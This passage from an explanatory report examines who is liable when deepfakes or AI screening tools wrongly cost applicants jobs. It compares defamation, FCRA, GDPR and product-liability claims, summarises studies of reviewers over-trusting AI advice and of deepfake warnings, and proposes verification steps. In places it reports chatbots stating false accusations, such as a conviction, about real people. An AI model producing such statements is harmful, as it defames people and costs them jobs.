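In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's output. The nurse would still have had to prove that the company was at fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

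The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the EU market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were careful. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, so a lost job doesn't count. If losing the job gave the nurse a medically recognised depression, she could claim for the depression and the income she lost because of it. She would have to prove that a defect in the screening software caused her illness, and it's doubtful whether failing to spot a good fake is a defect.

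### How contracts move the cost

A contract between the hospital and the screening company can't take away the nurse's rights, because she never signed it. It only decides whether the hospital or the screening company ultimately bears the cost, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise to pay the other side's losses from certain claims.

Suppose the nurse wins $50,000 from the hospital because it rejected her without sending her the report. If the screening company managed the notices and promised to cover the hospital's losses from its mistakes, the hospital can recover the money from the company. But vendors often cap what they owe at the past year's fees. If the hospital bought 400 reports at $50 each that year, the cap is $20,000 and the hospital pays the other $30,000.

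Vendors also commonly ask employers to promise to use reports lawfully and to indemnify the vendor against any claims if they don't. In an episode of Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire* about the June ruling against Workday, the lawyer Adam Brown advises employers to review warranties, indemnities and audit rights. A large hospital group can negotiate these terms, but a dental practice with eight employees will probably have to accept the vendor's.

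AI companies use contracts mainly to avoid liability. If their terms forbid customers from using a chatbot to make hiring decisions, they can argue that the recruiter misused it. A similar restriction helped Thomson Reuters avoid coverage under the FCRA in *Kidd*. Such a restriction wouldn't necessarily defeat a defamation claim, because a false accusation can harm someone whatever the terms say about using the chatbot.

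### When nobody can pay

An American candidate can lose a job because of a fake and have no one worth suing. This is most likely if the recruiter found the clip on Instagram without buying a report. In that case the FCRA doesn't apply, Section 230 protects Instagram, and the employer broke no law by believing the clip. The candidate could still try to sue the anonymous colleague who posted it, but that person may have deleted the account.

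The cost of suing can also leave a candidate without a remedy. A plaintiff who wins an FCRA case can recover legal fees, so a lawyer may take a small claim. In a defamation case each side usually pays its own lawyers, and in some states a plaintiff who loses early must also pay the defendant's, so a nurse who lost ten weeks' wages is unlikely to sue Google for defamation.

In Europe, she can sue at least the hospital over the same recruiter's search if she can prove that someone there saw the clip.

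### The claims compared

| Defendant | Claim | What the nurse must prove | Main defence | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Defamation | A false statement about her, fault and harm | It was a parody, or someone else made it | Finding the maker, who may have no money |
| Platform, US | Defamation | The same | Section 230 | Immunity continues even after she complains |
| Platform, EU | GDPR or national law | It broke a duty as controller, or ignored a notice | It only hosted the clip | *Russmedia* may not extend to social networks |
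| AI company, US | Defamation | A recruiter received a false statement, the company was negligent, and she suffered harm | Disclaimers and reasonable care | Getting the chat history, and showing what a careful company would have done |
| AI company, Germany | An order to stop | The false statement is the company's own | It only summarised other people's pages | Google plans to appeal the Munich ruling, and the clip's accusation came from a source |
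| Screening company, US | FCRA | An inaccurate report, unreasonable procedures and a lost job | It matched enough details | No accepted standard for checking fakes |
| Employer, US | FCRA, or discrimination law in some cases | It skipped a required step, or treated her worse because of a protected trait | It followed the rules and believed the report | Believing a fake is usually legal |
| Screening company or employer, EU and UK | Compensation under Article 82 | An infringement, damage and a link between them | It took reasonable steps | Showing that she would otherwise have got the job |

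## Which checks stop a fake from deciding an application?

The best check is probably to show the candidate the item and ask about it before anyone decides, because she may be the only person who knows it is fake. Human review of the tool's output helps much less, unless the reviewer can open the original post and look for evidence elsewhere.

### When do reviewers correct the tool?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job that needed strong maths. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test, so each decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone, while the others saw an AI tool's recommendations and knew how accurate it was. The results below cover each recruiter's last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

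| Recruiter's help | Followed the advice | Decided correctly | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Tool that was right 75% of the time | 53% | about 75% | about 30 seconds |
| Tool that was right 85% of the time | 74% | about 74% | about 19 seconds |
| Tool that was almost always right | 85% | about 85% | about 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% tool would have done better by following its recommendations. The difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% tools could easily be due to chance, but the difference in time is clear. Recruiters looked harder when they knew that the tool made more mistakes. Customers may therefore check a tool less carefully if its vendor advertises 99% accuracy.

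In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 Americans recruited online four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Four of the five were about equally qualified, and two of those four were white. Without AI recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. For well-paid jobs, when the AI recommended only white candidates, about 90% of choices favoured white candidates. When it recommended only non-white candidates, about 90% favoured non-white candidates. Even participants who rated the advice as poor often shifted towards it.

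Most of these people were not professional recruiters, and they lost nothing by following the tool because the candidates were equally good. But the nurse's situation is similar, in that nothing in her screening report contradicts the finding because the software has listed only the details that match.

Professionals can be more sceptical of AI advice without being better at spotting when it is bad. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,411 HR and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. But they followed a tool that used gender and nationality as often as one that ignored them, although they knew which tool they had. In later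 interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

The best evidence that people can correct a tool comes from child protection. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a glitch had produced some wrong risk scores. When the software marked a call for "mandatory" investigation, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of the calls with this mark, but 57% of those marked by mistake.

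These workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 out of 20, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They clearly corrected overstated scores only in the highest range. A fake accusation overstates the risk, which is the kind of error they corrected less well.

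The hotline workers could hear the call and open the underlying records, and they had done the job before they had the software. A recruiter with a two-page report has none of these advantages. Being free to override a tool isn't enough by itself. Zhao and Wei cite a study of 15 service companies in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test tended to hire worse people.

### Why can't a reviewer catch a fake from a label?

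*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation helps people only if it lets them check the answer. If software just claims that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to be sure, but if it draws the path, they can check it in seconds. The paper compiles 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation allowed checking, people working with the AI did better than either the AI alone or people alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so without the explanation.

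A "disparaging" label and a highlighted transcript of the nurse's clip let the reviewer check only that the words are insulting. To check who recorded them, the reviewer needs the video, the date the account opened and the nurse's other accounts.

A reviewer may not be able to spot a fake by watching the video. Dunham reports that when the company iProov tested 2,000 British and American consumers in 2025, only 0.1% correctly judged every image and video, even though iProov had told them to look for fakes. Getting every item right is a very strict test, and iProov sells identity verification. Still, a reviewer should not clear or reject an applicant because a clip looks real.

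### Does a warning fix the problem?

A screening company that suspects a fake might leave the clip in the report with a warning beside it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a similar approach in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In one experiment, people watched a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 to 3.

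- Viewers who got no warning gave an average of 2.14.
- Viewers who had just read that the video was a deepfake gave 0.62.
- Viewers of a version in which noise hid the confession gave −0.29.

The warning removed about 63% of the video's effect. Across the three experiments, the video influenced even people who believed the warning. Some may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't show them the video unless it mattered to the story, so its effect could be smaller in real life.

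Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a fake witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run, a case closer to a false article about the nurse. Among 1,250 British adults, a warning again reduced the accusation's effect without removing it. The researchers also gave the witness a foreign accent to make her less credible, but this didn't make the warning work better.

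If the company concludes that an item is fake, it should remove it, not just label it. People who have watched a suspect clip shouldn't make the hiring decision if the employer can avoid it. Fisher Phillips recommends a reviewer outside the hiring chain, mainly to keep information about religion, pregnancy or disability from managers. This could also keep fakes from them, although a small employer may have nobody to spare.

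### Building the checks into the report

Fisher Phillips also advises employers to let candidates explain damaging content before a final decision. This is legal advice, not an experimental result, but the hotline study gives some reason to expect it to work, because an explanation gives the reviewer information that the software lacks. The nurse can point to her real account in a minute, and a namesake or someone whose joke the software misread can clear things up just as quickly. The employer should show the candidate the item, with its address, before choosing someone else. In the US, the legally required notice may arrive only once the employer intends to reject the candidate.

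Asking doesn't help if nobody follows up the answer. Eric Eiswert's denial on the first day did not save his post.

The report should also address separately whether the account is the candidate's and whether the recording is real. An entry could read "account matches on name, town, employer and photo; candidate has not confirmed it; recording not tested", so that a reader can see what nobody has checked. If the clip is on somebody else's account, the first question becomes whether the clip is about the candidate.

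Requiring a second independent source is a weaker check than it sounds, because copies of one clip on three websites can pass for three sources. Taken literally, the rule would also exclude most genuine findings, since a real post usually exists only on its author's account. It makes more sense to require independent evidence that the account is the candidate's, such as her own confirmation or a link from a profile she is known to control. If the claim is about an event, the employer needs a source for the event. For example, a chatbot's claim of a conviction should be backed by a court record with a matching date of birth. This check would probably have prevented the cancellation of Ashley MacIsaac's concert.

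Saving the original file, its address and the time of collection makes most of the other checks possible, though it doesn't stop a fake by itself. Fisher Phillips advises employers to delete social-media data after the decision unless they have a legitimate reason to keep it, such as defending a legal claim. An employer could follow this advice by keeping the disputed item and deleting the rest of the profile.

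A company that deletes everything about a refuted clip may find it again next month and treat it as new, so it needs to keep a short record of the account, the address and some way to recognise the clip. An ordinary hash isn't enough because it changes when the video is compressed again, so the software should compare the sound or the transcript as well. The record protects the nurse only at that company, because a competitor or a recruiter with a chatbot will not have it.

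An applicant who wins a dispute over a fabricated item can still get the job if the employer holds the post open. A fixed limit of perhaps ten business days would suit most employers, provided they use the time to check the item themselves. A hospital that hires nurses every month can also easily promise the applicant the next opening.

### What the checks cost

In the earlier example, a company screens 100,000 people and has adverse findings on 5,000. If someone spent 15 minutes asking each of the 5,000 about the finding, and three hours on each of 500 serious, disputed cases, the work would take 2,750 hours. At $40 an hour, roughly what Dell'Acqua's recruiters charged, that would cost $110,000, or $1.10 per person screened.

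If 1% of the findings are fake, there are 50 fakes. The nurse in the earlier example lost $15,000 in wages, so the checks would be worth their cost if they saved eight jobs like hers. If only 0.1% are fake, there are five, and the checks would be worth their cost only if they also caught enough wrong-person matches and misread jokes. These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of an unfilled post. The employer pays for the checks while the candidate gets most of the benefit, so many employers probably won't do them voluntarily.

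The employment lawyer Tracey Diamond told Dunham that employers should be protected if they conduct a thorough workplace investigation and reasonably reach the wrong conclusion.

Some candidates will lie. Asking about a real post gives its author a chance to delete it, so the employer should save a copy first. If the candidate denies owning the account, the employer should test the denial instead of accepting or dismissing it. Dates, contacts and the platform's response to an impersonation report can support or undermine it. A few liars will get through, particularly when the post is minor and nobody looks further.

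### A rule for deciding how much to check

Employers can't investigate every post. A workable rule is to check a post more carefully when wrongly believing or dismissing it would do more harm, but never to accept weaker proof because the accusation is more serious. Otherwise, a forger could get a fake accepted by making the accusation worse.

The table shows how the rule applies to a post joking that the candidate needs cannabis to survive night shifts, and to a video in which the candidate seems to threaten to shoot a former manager.

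| Step | Drug joke | Alleged threat |
|---|---|---|
| Is it relevant? | Usually not, so leave it out | Yes |
| Save | A screenshot and the address | The video with sound, the address, the time and the account details, that day |
| Ask the candidate | By email, if the joke could affect the decision | By phone that day, unless the police ask the employer to wait |
| If the candidate denies it | Drop it unless there is already good evidence that the account is theirs | Someone outside the hiring chain checks the account, calls the former employer and, if needed, hires an expert |
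| The post | No delay | Hold it while the checks continue, up to a set limit |
| If nobody can settle it | Ignore it | Don't treat it as a finding |

The employer should tell the police and the former manager about a credible threat immediately, because the manager's safety can't wait for an expert. It should also say that nobody has confirmed who made the video, since police could endanger the candidate if they believe a fake.

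The last cell is the hardest to defend. A hospital may think hiring a violent person is far worse than turning away an innocent one. That is a good reason to spend longer checking and ask for more references, and some employers will still choose someone else. But if an unproven threat is enough to reject a candidate, anyone with a voice-cloning tool can get a candidate rejected.

### What candidates can do

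Candidates can search for their own name with their town and employer, ask a couple of chatbots about themselves, and look on each big platform for accounts that use their name or photo. They should do this before applying and repeat it while they wait for an answer.

Suppose the nurse searches every 30 days and each search finds whatever is there. If the impostor posts the clip 21 days before the hospital's scan, the nurse has a 70% chance of finding it before the scan. If the impostor posts it five days before, her chance is 17%. Even if she finds it first, Instagram has to remove it before the scan.

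She can also ask the hospital which screening company it uses and request her file from that company. The CFPB's list of consumer reporting companies is a starting point in the US, but few people will write to every company on it. In Europe she can use access requests instead.

If an applicant lists her real accounts on her application, a reviewer can compare them with a fake one. The employer may also read them, so this makes sense only if she is comfortable with what they contain.

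If an applicant finds a fake about herself, she should save the evidence before reporting it and have a short, dated statement ready to send. If she publishes a rebuttal, she should keep the accusation out of the headline.

These checks do little to help the nurse if she never sees the report. The employer always knows that the clip has come up, but she may not, and she can't dispute an item when she doesn't know which company holds it or when nobody kept a file.
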